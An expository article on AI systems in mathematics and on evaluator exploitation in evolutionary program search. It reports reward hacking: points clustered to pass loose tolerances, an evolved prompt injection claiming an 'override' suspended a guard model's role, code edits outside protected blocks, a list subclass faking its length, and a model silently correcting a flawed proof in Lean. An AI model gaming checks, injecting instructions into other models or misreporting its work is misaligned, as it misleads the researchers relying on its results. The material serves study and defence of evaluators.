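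Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in generalizer mode and scored each program by the average size of its sets, relative to the grid, over many large values of *p*. One of its constructions works for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Call a number a square if it equals some *t*² in this arithmetic. For *p* = 5 the squares are 0, 1 and 4. With *g* = (*p* − 1)/4, the set consists of

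- the points (*x*, *y*, *z*) for which *y* + *z* + *x*² + *g* and *y* − *z* + *x*² + *g* are both squares,
- the points (0, *y*, *z*) for which *y* + *z*² is a square,
- the points (0, *y*, 0).

A short calculation shows that this is a Kakeya set. For a direction (1, *b*, *c*), start the line at the point with *x* = 0, *y* = (*b*² + *c*²)/4 − *g* and *z* = *bc*/2. After *x* steps, the two expressions in the first condition equal (*x* + (*b* + *c*)/2)² and (*x* + (*b* − *c*)/2)². Both are squares, so the whole line is in the set. For a direction (0, *b*, 1), the points (0, *b*²/4 + *bt*, *t*) form a line, and *y* + *z*² equals (*t* + *b*/2)², which is also a square, so this line is in the set too. The only direction left is (0, 1, 0), and the third group of points is a line in that direction.

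Counting the points is harder because the groups overlap where *x* = 0. For *p* = 5, each of the other four layers has 9 points, since there are three choices for each of the two squares. The layer *x* = 0 has 17 points, so the total is 53. Deep Think, a Google system for long mathematical arguments, derived general formulas for sizes like this one, with proofs. For this construction the formula is

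*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8.

At *p* = 5 the formula gives 31.25 + 21.875 − 0.125 = 53, the correct count. It also matches a direct count of 697 points at *p* = 13. At *p* = 7, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, it gives 128.5 points, so it can't be right for every prime.

Georgiev and colleagues compared Deep Think's formulas with the sizes they had already computed for several primes. Agreement gave them some confidence that the proofs were right, although the comparison tested only the formulas' values, not the reasoning behind them. If someone had already proved that the true size is given by some cubic formula, four matching sizes would prove a proposed cubic correct, because two different cubics can agree at no more than three values of *p*. Without that earlier result, matching sizes are strong evidence for the formula but don't prove it.

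Georgiev and colleagues wanted certainty about one construction, so they used AlphaProof to turn Deep Think's proof into a complete proof in Lean. This worked only because the proof was simple enough and Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained everything the proof needed. They describe the three-dimensional proofs as long but fairly elementary counting arguments.

A person can also use Lean to verify a single set without a general formula. They write the checker in Lean, prove once that it accepts only Kakeya sets, and have the kernel run it on a particular list of points. The proof ensures that no error in the checker can make it accept a set that isn't Kakeya. But running it on the 53 points would prove the claim only for *p* = 5, whereas the AlphaProof route covers infinitely many primes.

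The table gives the sizes of the best constructions that the team reports, again for primes with remainder 1.

| Dimension | Size of the set | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 | computed counts at several primes; AlphaProof and Lean for one construction |
| 4 | *p*⁴/8 + 19*p*³/32 + 11*p*²/16, with an error on the order of *p*√*p* | people, by hand |
| 5 | *p*⁵/16 + 47*p*⁴/128 + 177*p*³/256, with an error on the order of *p*²√*p* | people, by hand |

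In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a link to elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations. The number of solutions of such an equation in this arithmetic is close to *p* but varies irregularly, by up to about 2√*p*. The size of the set therefore has no simple exact formula, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof. Comparing the formula with computed counts didn't help either, because an error "on the order of" *p*√*p* allows any constant in front, so no finite list of counts can contradict it. Georgiev and colleagues had to check the reasoning themselves, and did the same in five dimensions.

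The improvements are small because, in all three dimensions, the two largest terms match an earlier construction and only the later terms are new. The four-dimensional set is identical, up to a change of variables, to the earlier one outside a three-dimensional slice, although the team had not explicitly given AlphaEvolve the paper describing it. Georgiev and colleagues think ordinary experimentation might have found the new set with much more work. The case is better evidence about how a program can lead to a theorem than about AlphaEvolve's originality.

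### Finds that people reworked

For Nikodym sets, where the goal is to leave out as many points as possible, the same route failed at the second step, and a person produced the final theorem. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built a promising example from complicated surfaces given by equations of high degree, but Deep Think had trouble analyzing it. The team simplified the idea by hand, using surfaces of lower degree and probabilistic arguments. Their construction was better than AlphaEvolve's and improved on the best one known. Tao covered the details in a separate paper.

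The new bound says that for any fixed dimension *d* of at least 3, there is a Nikodym set that leaves out about

((*d* − 2)/log 2 + 1) × *p*ᵈ⁻¹ log *p*

of the *p*ᵈ points when *p* is large. In three dimensions the factor in the outer brackets is about 2.44. No evaluator score supports this bound, because it covers all large primes and rests on a written proof. AlphaEvolve's contribution was to suggest where to look. That is still useful, but it means that the scores along the way are no evidence for the theorem.

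People may find structure in a program that the evaluator did not measure. In October 2025, a group of mathematicians wanted to know how large the *d*-invariant can be. This quantity loosely describes how complicated the network of card swaps between two orderings of a deck is. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. The group studied the networks the program picked out and found that they were high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked for or expected.

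### Which Navier–Stokes problem?

A Lean proof removes doubts about the reasoning, but not about whether the formal statement expresses what people meant, as Tao's example of the wrongly translated inequality showed. A much larger case in September 2026 raised this question at several levels. It involved a swarm of language-model agents instead of an evolutionary search, with Lean as the checker.

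The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that about 10,000 agents had found a proof that they can, about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify the result in Lean. AlphaProof's difficulties with the four-dimensional Kakeya proof in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can formalize.

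The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid. Statements C and D say that a smooth force can lead to a breakdown. A and C concern unbounded space, while B and D concern space that repeats periodically. OpenAI says that it has proved C and D and that it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

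Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts usually leave the force out of the equations, assuming it doesn't affect whether a breakdown occurs. OpenAI's proof depends on the force, and nobody knows whether the method can be extended to work without it. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this a controversial loophole. Here the mismatch is between the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it and as many mathematicians understood it, and a perfect translation into Lean would preserve it.

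Statements A and B are still open. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) describes a possible way to disprove B and comes with a Lean library, which illustrates another way that a result "verified in Lean" can fall short of the claim a reader has in mind. The library does not contain the Navier–Stokes equations. Its theorems are about sequences of numbers and functions of time, and the fluid enters only through their assumptions. Lean has confirmed that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but proving in Lean that an actual solution of the equations satisfies those assumptions remains to be done, as the paper acknowledges.

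The definitions in the formal statement of OpenAI's proof also need checking. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives all four Clay statements in Lean, so a reviewer can compare the definitions with an independent version. Reviewers have little other experience to draw on. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) names only a few other groups that have formalized theorems about similar equations.

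According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", and that independent review of the 166-page text was still incomplete. The review includes checking that the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim. Quanta Magazine writes that the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence in the result.

### When the text and the Lean proof differ

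That confidence applies to the theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that it does not extend to the 166 pages, because the Lean proof is a different proof. A reader might assume otherwise, since OpenAI's code repository describes the Lean files as formalizations of the results in the text.

They begin with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that both factors are non-negative. At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write the wrong argument as a Lean proof. It instead returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who assumed that Lean had checked the original argument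 would have wrongly concluded that it was correct.

This happens because the AI system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it and uses the text only as a guide. If the text contains an error, the quickest way to succeed is to fix it in the code without reporting it. The kernel reliably checks whether the Lean code proves the theorem, but it doesn't receive the text, so it can't check whether the two agree.

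Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes proof by comparing the text with the code. The first is in a lemma about an equation whose solution φ depends on a known smooth function *F* of two variables. The lemma bounds φ and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* in the text, but *m* + 5 in the corresponding Lean theorem.

Both arguments split *F* into waves of different frequencies. Solving the equation divides each wave by a number that can be as small as about one over its frequency, which uses up one of the extra derivatives. In the text, three extra derivatives remain, which gives a sum of terms of size 1/*r*³, where *r* is the frequency. In two dimensions there are about *r* waves of frequency near *r*, so together they contribute about 1/*r*², and the sum is finite. The Lean proof instead uses a sum with fourth powers, which requires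 one more derivative, so Lean has not confirmed the stronger bound in the text. Lean accepted the final theorem without that bound, so the theorem doesn't need it.

The second, deeper difference is in a step towards showing that the velocity is unique. The text bounds a pressure term using one measure of how far apart two solutions are, while the Lean version uses that measure and a second one, which involves the rate of change of the difference. The second measure appears because the Lean proof uses an easier special case instead of citing, as the text does, a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. According to Bastounis and colleagues, the two bounds are hard to compare.

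They also show ChatGPT agreeing with them about both differences, but this adds little because their prompts said they were concerned about a mistranslation and asked the model to find one. The comparison of formulas is much better evidence. They quote the Lean code and give its location, so readers can check it. They do not claim that the text is wrong, and they accept that the theorem has been proved in Lean.

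Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch, which the team had needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That would not undermine the theorem, and Hansen himself thinks the Lean code reflects a genuine solution. But if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one, and people still have to check the other.

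A reader who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof once reviewers have confirmed the statement, but anyone who wants to use one of the lemmas or extend the method to the unforced problem needs to understand the argument itself. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but find the manuscript very hard to read. Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the AlphaEvolve survey, told NPR that the paper needs serious rewriting before it can teach the field much.

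Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that faithful translation is hard in principle. They present a theoretical result that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can answer for every program. Such results concern a procedure that must work for every possible text. A comparison can still succeed for a particular paper, and the two examples above came from such a comparison. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't avoid the problem, since someone would then have to check that translation.

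A more practical approach is to keep the written and formal proofs aligned from the start. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, matches each lemma in a detailed written proof with a named item in the formal one, and each "by Lemma L" with a use of that item. This requires a longer written proof than usual, and the matching gives evidence only about the parts it covers. Matching alone might not have caught the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes lemma, because a formal lemma can have the right name and still use five derivatives where the text says four. But it would show a reviewer which two statements to compare.

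Many results don't even have a Lean proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and only some of them come with a machine-checked proof. People have to check the rest by reading them. Later that month, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Clay prize problem. Hindustan Times reports that the company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so other mathematicians can't check it yet.

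## Case reports of programs that exploited their evaluators

A proof can establish how good a finished construction is, but during the search only the score determines which programs are kept. The search can find a flaw in the scoring code more easily than a better solution. Researchers call a high score reached through such a flaw evaluator exploitation or reward hacking. The flaws in the published cases range from a loose rounding tolerance to a missing line of code.

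### Points piled almost on top of one another

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Their first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of the points in almost the same place.

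A triangle is enough to show how this works. Take an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 and cut off each corner at a distance *t* along both sides. This leaves a convex hexagon with three long sides and three sides of length *t*. From any vertex, the four vertices near the other two corners are at distances

1 − 2*t*, √(1 − 3*t* + 3*t*²), √(1 − 3*t* + 3*t*²) and 1 − *t*.

The largest and smallest of these distances differ by exactly *t*. If *t* is 10⁻¹⁰ and the evaluator ignores differences below 10⁻⁹, all six vertices pass and the hexagon appears to answer Erdős's question. With a stricter tolerance, a smaller cut would still pass. The trick is visible in a plot, where the hexagon looks like a triangle.

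The repaired evaluator scaled each polygon so that the two vertices farthest apart were at distance 1. For each vertex, it picked the four distances to other vertices that were closest in value and computed an error from the largest ratio between one of them and their mean. It then divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side.

Squaring the shortest side matters. The paper prints the ratio itself, which is never below 1, but the effect is easier to see with the excess over 1, which is zero for an exact solution. For the cut triangle the excess is about *t*/2. Dividing it by the shortest side would give 1/2 however small *t* is, which is still a better (lower) score than the 0.73 of a regular hexagon, a shape far from a solution. Dividing by the square gives 1/(2*t*), or 5 billion when *t* is 10⁻¹⁰, against 1.46 for the regular hexagon, so piling up points no longer improves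 the score.

With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, but mathematicians already knew that such polygons exist. It found none in which every vertex has four.

### Cylinders and sofas

For some other problems, the same team designed the evaluator to guard against numerical tricks. One problem asks for seven endless cylinders of radius 1, each touching all the others. Two such cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so the evaluator summed the squared deviations from 2. But the usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a quantity that approaches zero as the lines become parallel, which magnifies rounding errors. The evaluator therefore required all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. AlphaEvolve then reached a total squared deviation of about 10⁻²³ for seven cylinders,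 which earlier researchers had proved possible. For eight, it never got below 0.003.

The moving sofa problem asks for the flat shape of largest area that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions. If the evaluator had checked only those positions, a plank 1 wide and 10 long could have passed with just two, one in each arm of the corridor, with a quarter turn between them. It would have scored 10, its area, although mathematicians have proved that no sofa can have an area above about 2.2195, and a longer plank would have scored even higher.

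Georgiev and colleagues smoothed the paths so that each step was tiny, and in a three-dimensional version they counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. Because of this strict count, they can guarantee a volume of only 1.81 for their best three-dimensional sofa, although they estimate it at 1.84. The guaranteed volume is still larger than the estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs.

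They use the phrase "leaky verifier" for an evaluator that checks a condition at only finitely many points when the condition must hold at every point, as in the cosine example. They also mention unreliable answers from cheap language models as a loophole, and two of their experiments show how that happens.

### Language models inside the evaluator

In a guessing game, the evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A correct guess earned 1,000 units. The program could pay 1 unit for the function's value at a point, or 10 units to ask an "oracle" a simple question. The oracle was a language model that knew the function and had instructions never to reveal it. Each program faced about a hundred functions and asked several questions about each, so the team could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle.

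Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones worded their questions so that the oracle revealed the function, beginning its answer by explaining how to decide whether 1/(*x* + 6) is periodic. The best programs then differed mainly in how quickly they got the oracle to do this.

The team restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This closed the leak, but the cheap model often answered wrongly when the function or the question was complicated. The programs still beat a version that could not consult language models, though they were less reliable than the team had hoped.

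The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions. A perfect strategy is to ask a guard, "If I asked you whether the $110 is behind Door A, would you say yes?" The liar has to lie about his own lie, so the answer always correctly indicates whether the $110 is there.

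AlphaEvolve found this strategy within minutes. The evaluator tested it on all 36 arrangements of guards and doors, with cheap language models playing the guards. The strategy earned only $83 on average because the models mishandled the nested question. The search then rewrote the wording.

| What the program put to the guard | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| The nested question | $83 |
| The nested question, reworded or introduced with more explanation | $93 to $94 |
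| A plain question, presented as an objective fact-check | $96 |
| A plain question, to be answered as the truthful guard would | $98 |
| A plain question, after a claim that a system error required the truth | $103 |
| A plain question, after a claim that an override had suspended the guard's role | $110 |

The last version has a perfect score but does not solve the puzzle, because a lying guard who followed the rules would lie in reply. The evaluator gave a correct strategy less than full marks, which left room for the score to improve, and then gave full marks to a manipulation. This exploit was easy to spot because the model openly proposed prompt injection, an attack on another model's instructions, in its notes during the search.

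### A ranking function that read the clock

A program can also score well by using information that its author never meant to provide. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) applied AlphaEvolve to a question about singularities, the points where a geometric shape crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. Mathematicians remove singularities by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which gives each stage a value that keeps falling. If the values are non-negative whole numbers, they can't fall forever, so the process must stop. In number systems where *p* copies of 1 add up to 0, nobody knows a ranking function that works in four or more dimensions.

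The evaluator ran a simplified simulation of the process on a set of test shapes, for at most 30 steps each, and counted how often the proposed function failed to fall as required. In the first few runs, some functions exploited the evaluator by using signals that changed with time. Bérczi gives the example of the number of exceptional divisors created so far. An exceptional divisor is the new piece that a blow-up adds to the shape, so this number roughly matches the number of steps.

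A function equal to 30 minus the number of steps shows why this is worthless. It decreases at every step on every test shape and never drops below zero, because the simulation stops in time. It would decrease the same way during a process that never ended.

Bérczi's repair gives the ranking function only a fixed list of 26 features computed from the current state. The evaluator also runs the function twice on the same features and rejects it if the answers differ. This check detects randomness and hidden memory, but it cannot detect a clock among the features, because the function receives the same time in both runs. Preventing that exploit depends on which features are on the list.

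Choosing the features is difficult because it takes a geometer to tell whether a feature legitimately describes the shape or just tracks the number of steps taken. One of the 26 features is the total multiplicity of the exceptional divisors in the current state, which can grow from step to step. In both of the whole-number ranking functions that the paper presents as successes, the fourth of five components falls as this total rises. Bérczi has a good reason to include such features, since proper resolution algorithms also use the exceptional divisors to record earlier blow-ups. The first three components take precedence over the fourth in the ranking, so this alone isn't evidence that the final functions exploit the evaluator.

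### Keeping the whole cache

Some evaluators measure quality correctly but don't check that the program did the job at all. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to reduce the memory that language models use. As a model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the KV cache. The evolved program rated the tokens and returned a list of those to keep. The evaluator then measured how well the model answered questions about long texts with the reduced cache.

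The last line of the selection code was

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

The function `argpartition` returns the positions of all tokens, ordered so that the *k* highest-rated come last, and the slice `[-k:]` keeps only those *k*. For example, with ratings 5, 1, 9 and 2 and *k* equal to 2, the function can return positions 1, 3, 0 and 2, counting from zero, and the slice keeps 0 and 2. In two of four runs, a rewrite dropped the slice, so the program returned every position and the model kept its whole cache.

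The evaluator never counted the returned tokens, so these programs ranked highest. With a target of discarding 88% of the cache, they scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model that discards nothing. The researchers found this suspicious, inspected the tokens, and saw that the programs had kept all of them. When they restored the slice and reran the same programs, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, both below the 70.6 scored by AdaSnapKV, an existing method. The evaluator now requires programs of this type to return exactly the permitted number of positions, without repeats, and treats any violation as invalid output rather than as a low score.

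A one-line check would have prevented all this. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) argues that performance problems in computer systems suit automated search partly because such checks are straightforward. For example, one can easily confirm that a load balancer schedules all its tasks. These checks are easy to write, but the cache case suggests that they help only if somebody thinks of writing them.

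One of their own tasks shows what could go unnoticed without the missing line. The program spreads the "experts", separate parts of a large language model, over several chips. Half of the score depends on speed and the other half on balance, which is the average load per chip divided by the highest load. Suppose four experts with loads of 70, 10, 10 and 10 must share two chips. If no expert can be split, the best arrangement puts 70 on one chip and 30 on the other, for a balance of 50/70, or 0.71. A program that left out the busiest expert and one of the others would have 10 on each chip and a perfect balance of 1, while handling only a fifth of the work. The formula doesn't account for omitted experts, so the evaluator has to check separately that every expert is assigned to a chip.

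Cheng and colleagues describe similar conditions for other tasks. A scheduling policy is valid only if every job meets its deadline, and a program that reorders a table must not change its contents. The search software ShinkaEvolve builds only on programs that have passed a correctness test. OpenEvolve, which produced the cache programs, has no such test, so its users have to put the conditions into the evaluator themselves.

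### Edits outside the permitted block

In a longer run, Poudel and colleagues saw the search remove the same slice from code it was not supposed to change. They had put the selection code outside the editable part of the file, which comments marked at its beginning and end. After 1,073 rewrites, the best program sensibly combined three signals and scored 90.7 on the main test, about half a point below the researchers' own best method. At rewrite 1,264, a new best program scored 95.6, but the search had rewritten the protected selection code without the slice.

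The markers were only comments. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention them, and the function that applied the language model's edits did not enforce them. An earlier edit in the same run had therefore been able to cut a protected list of 22 data fields to 5.

The researchers discarded the later program as a measurement error and reported the earlier one. They also drafted a fix in which the editing function rejects changes outside the block, the prompt includes the rule, and the evaluator checks for programs that return everything. They can't tell whether the legitimate discovery at rewrite 1,073 was typical or lucky, because only one of three planned long runs finished.

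### How an exploit takes over a population

Dropping five characters is a rare slip, but if one rewrite in a thousand makes it, a run of 1,500 rewrites has a 78% chance of including it at least once. In ordinary programming, a slip usually makes a program worse and someone removes it, but this one gave the program the best score in the run, so the search kept it and built on it.

Evolutionary search draws its parents mostly from high-scoring programs, and the language model tends to leave unrelated lines unchanged, so most descendants keep the flaw. A descendant that happens to restore the slice drops from 95.6 to 68.2 or lower and loses out to its siblings, so selection works against accidental repairs. If the number of flawed programs doubled each generation, the descendants of a single one among 1,000 would be the majority after nine generations. Growth in real systems is less regular,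 but the flawed share still grows.

Separate populations slow the spread of an exploit but don't stop it. OpenEvolve regularly copies programs from one island to the next, and in the four cache runs it copied at least a quarter of them every five to ten generations. FunSearch's regular restarts can even help an exploit spread, because the islands without it are the most likely to be emptied and may then receive a copy of it.

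An exploit also stops the search from improving what the user wanted. The two flawed cache programs both scored 95.6, although one rated tokens far better than the other. When a program keeps every token, its ratings don't affect its score, so the search can't select for a better rating formula.

When an exploit works only some of the time, selection improves it. The logic puzzle programs went from $96 to $110 through better and better manipulation, and the guessing programs got faster at getting the oracle to make a mistake. After enough rounds, an accidental exploit can look like a deliberate strategy, even if no step involved a plan to deceive anyone.

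### Why these cases give no rate

The closest these reports come to a frequency is two exploited runs out of four, on one task with one missing check and one fairly small language model. Georgiev and colleagues mention that they observed cheating in their experiments but give no count across the 67 problems. Such reports can't provide a rate, because they leave out exploits that nobody noticed or that someone fixed without writing about them.

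The cases people noticed are probably also the crudest. The cache programs were caught because they scored almost exactly as well as no compression at all. A program that kept 20% of the tokens when it should have kept 12% might have scored a few points above programs that followed the limit, and it would have looked like a modest discovery. An open mathematical record has no known maximum that would make a false score look suspicious, although an exact check of the final construction would still expose it. Case reports may also make exploits seem more common than they are, because a program that persuades a guard to abandon its role makes a better story than hundreds of uneventful runs.

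## How users and designers catch exploits

In most of the published cases, someone found the exploit by looking at the output and becoming suspicious. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a Google DeepMind study of how users do this in practice, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The participants, some of whom rarely write code, worked on their own research problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and ran more than 2,300 experiments.

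The researchers introduced each participant to the system in a 45-minute session and interviewed them three to four weeks later. They also analyzed all the experiment logs and the messages in a chat channel that the participants shared with AlphaEvolve's developers. Two researchers independently sorted the interviews and messages into themes, then reconciled their results.

### Progress that turned out to be cheating

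Participants described a problem in ordinary language, and an AI assistant drafted the starting program and the evaluator for them to correct. AlphaEvolve could not change the evaluator during a run. Even so, Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure pattern. One participant reported that the search had invented its own kind of list and redefined what its length meant. A few lines of Python are enough to do this:

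```
class LongList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000
```

A program can return a `LongList`, an object that holds three points but for which Python's `len` function returns 1,000. An evaluator that scores a set of points with `len` would give it a score of 1,000. If the evaluator also loops over the points to look for conflicts, it checks only the three real points and finds no conflicts. The exploit doesn't change the evaluator's code, but it works because the evaluator relies on an object that the program supplied.

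Another participant said that often, when they thought the search was doing well, "it was cheating." Few users read the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines. Users judged progress mainly from the score curve, the constructions, and pictures the evaluator can draw of each candidate. The curve typically rises quickly and then flattens, and users asked whether rounding error or luck could explain the later gains. Some let a run continue to see whether simpler solutions would appear.

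Pictures are good at exposing crude exploits. The polygon with its corners barely cut off looks like a triangle, and a drawing of the `LongList` would show three points beside a score of 1,000. But a picture can't show an overlap of one millionth, and it shows little about 593 balls in 11 dimensions. A sudden jump in the score doesn't always mean an exploit, because a real discovery can cause one too.

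When users found a problem, they corrected the setup and started again. One participant's log for a matrix problem shows a series of short experiments followed by runs of several days. These restarts produced dozens of slightly different versions that people had trouble telling apart. The AI assistant could also undo earlier repairs. A participant complained that asking it to update one function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code."

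For his work on ranking functions, which Bäuerle and colleagues list among the papers from the study, Bérczi ran about eleven experiments lasting from three hours to two days. He spent the most time on the test shapes, features, penalties and stopping rules. Plots of how the ranking changed on one reference shape, and counts of violations, helped reveal when a perfect score came from weak tests or a scoring error.

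Other users give different estimates of the effort. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, reports unintentional reward hacking and says that building a good environment took a lot of work. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem. Many of their problems already had a precise quantity to maximize, which probably explains part of the difference.

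The study shows that expert users repeatedly encountered exploits, but not how often, because it doesn't count the affected experiments and interviews can only reveal exploits that someone noticed. Bäuerle and colleagues also built the interface they evaluated, and they had no comparison group working without it. Their participants could ask the developers for help and had no strict limit on computing, so restarting was easier for them than it would be for most users.

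### Reviewing the evaluator before the run

AlphaEvolve's interface is meant to catch flaws before an expensive run begins. Users first run the starting program and the evaluator in an isolated test area and look at the resulting scores and pictures. A critique agent, a language model with a list of exploits the AlphaEvolve team has seen, also reads the setup and reports weaknesses.

Participants said the agent helped them find flaws faster, but Bäuerle and colleagues did not compare runs with and without it, and they describe the evidence for several of their tools as limited. Exploits were still common after the agent had reviewed the setup.

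The agent will probably miss some exploits because it looks for known patterns, and before the run it can inspect only the naive starting program, which doesn't exploit anything yet. It may also lack the expertise to spot a subtle flaw, such as a hidden clock among Bérczi's features. If similar language models write and review the evaluator, they may overlook the same mistake.

As a related step, Cheng and colleagues recommend dividing the problem description into the problem, the evaluation criteria and the background, and having language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini polish it before the search. They consider this crucial for preventing exploits, but that is also a judgment from experience.

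### A second agent that inspects high scorers

Another approach is to review programs during the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a search system called Vesper. After a program passes the evaluator, a second AI agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper doesn't use rejected programs as parents, so later programs can't inherit the exploits that the reviewer catches.

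Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles into a square, with and without the reviewer. Each run had a budget of 40 million tokens. The reviewer was always GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a cheap model, while the programs came either from that model or from the stronger GPT-5.2-Codex. In some runs the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model that wrote the programs | Database | Best score without reviewer | Best score with reviewer | Programs flagged |
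|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 2.63599 | 2.63110 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 2.63586 | 2.62721 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 2.63598 | 2.61232 | 0% |

Without the reviewer, the stronger model's highest recorded scores were above 10 billion. The table leaves out all scores above 3, which no valid packing can reach. The 26 circles have a total area of at most 1, and the sum of their radii would be largest if they were all the same size, at about 2.88.

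After a one-line filter removed the impossible scores, the stronger model's best score was the same with and without the reviewer in one setting and lower with it in the other. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the reviewer helped this model, but that is true only if the impossible scores count. Reviewing also used part of the budget. Without the database, the stronger model averaged 338 programs with the reviewer and 452 without it.

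These results come from only two runs per setting, and the table gives only the better one, so it could hide a run that exploits had taken over. Nobody measured how many flagged programs were real exploits or how many exploits the reviewer missed. Circle packing is also a poor test of the reviewer, because code can check a packing exactly and quickly. A reviewer would be more valuable where no such check exists.

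The paper also concludes that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, based on the smaller model having no flagged programs. However, *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains a model to do machine-learning engineering, found exploits particularly in its smaller models when the tasks were difficult. Some shuffled a sample answer file and submitted it. The relationship between capability and exploitation probably depends on whether a model can make progress honestly as well as on whether it can find a flaw.

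Vesper's AI reviewer can only remove programs. This limits the harm from relying on a language model's judgment, which evaluators were supposed to make unnecessary. If the reviewer rejects a good program, the search loses a candidate, and if it approves an exploit, the search is no worse off than it would have been without a reviewer, apart from the resources spent on the review. Neither mistake can make a false result pass a sound final check.

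This reply is convincing when such a check exists. Without one, people may wrongly treat the reviewer's approval as evidence that the program is free of exploits. The exploits that survive are the ones the reviewer misses, and it will mostly miss their descendants too. A reviewer that catches nine out of ten exploits may reduce the final number by much less than 90%. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that looked for weaknesses in a language model and also fooled the model scoring its results.

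### Restricting what the search can edit

Designers can stop a search from removing a rule by putting the rule in code that the search can't change. Cheng and colleagues report that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it proposed limited edits. In one task, which assigns AI models to chips, a program deleted the variable containing the memory limit, caught the resulting error, and continued as if there were no limit. In another, a program that should only have chosen routes for sending data left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90%.

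Cheng and colleagues write that limiting edits would have protected the memory limit, because that limit can be placed outside the editable block. But this works only if the software enforces the boundary, and OpenEvolve 0.5.1 did not in the cache experiments. Poudel and colleagues estimate that about ten lines of code would fix this.

A stronger design prevents the search from modifying the evaluator. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well an AI agent can improve the code that connects a language model to its tools. The agent can read the expected answers and earlier scores, but can write only to its own code and workspace. The scoring programs and the count of attempts stay in a separate system. Write protection alone would not stop the agent from copying expected answers into its own code or looking them up online. *Evo-Bench* has separate controls for web searches and lists evading these controls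 as another form of reward hacking.

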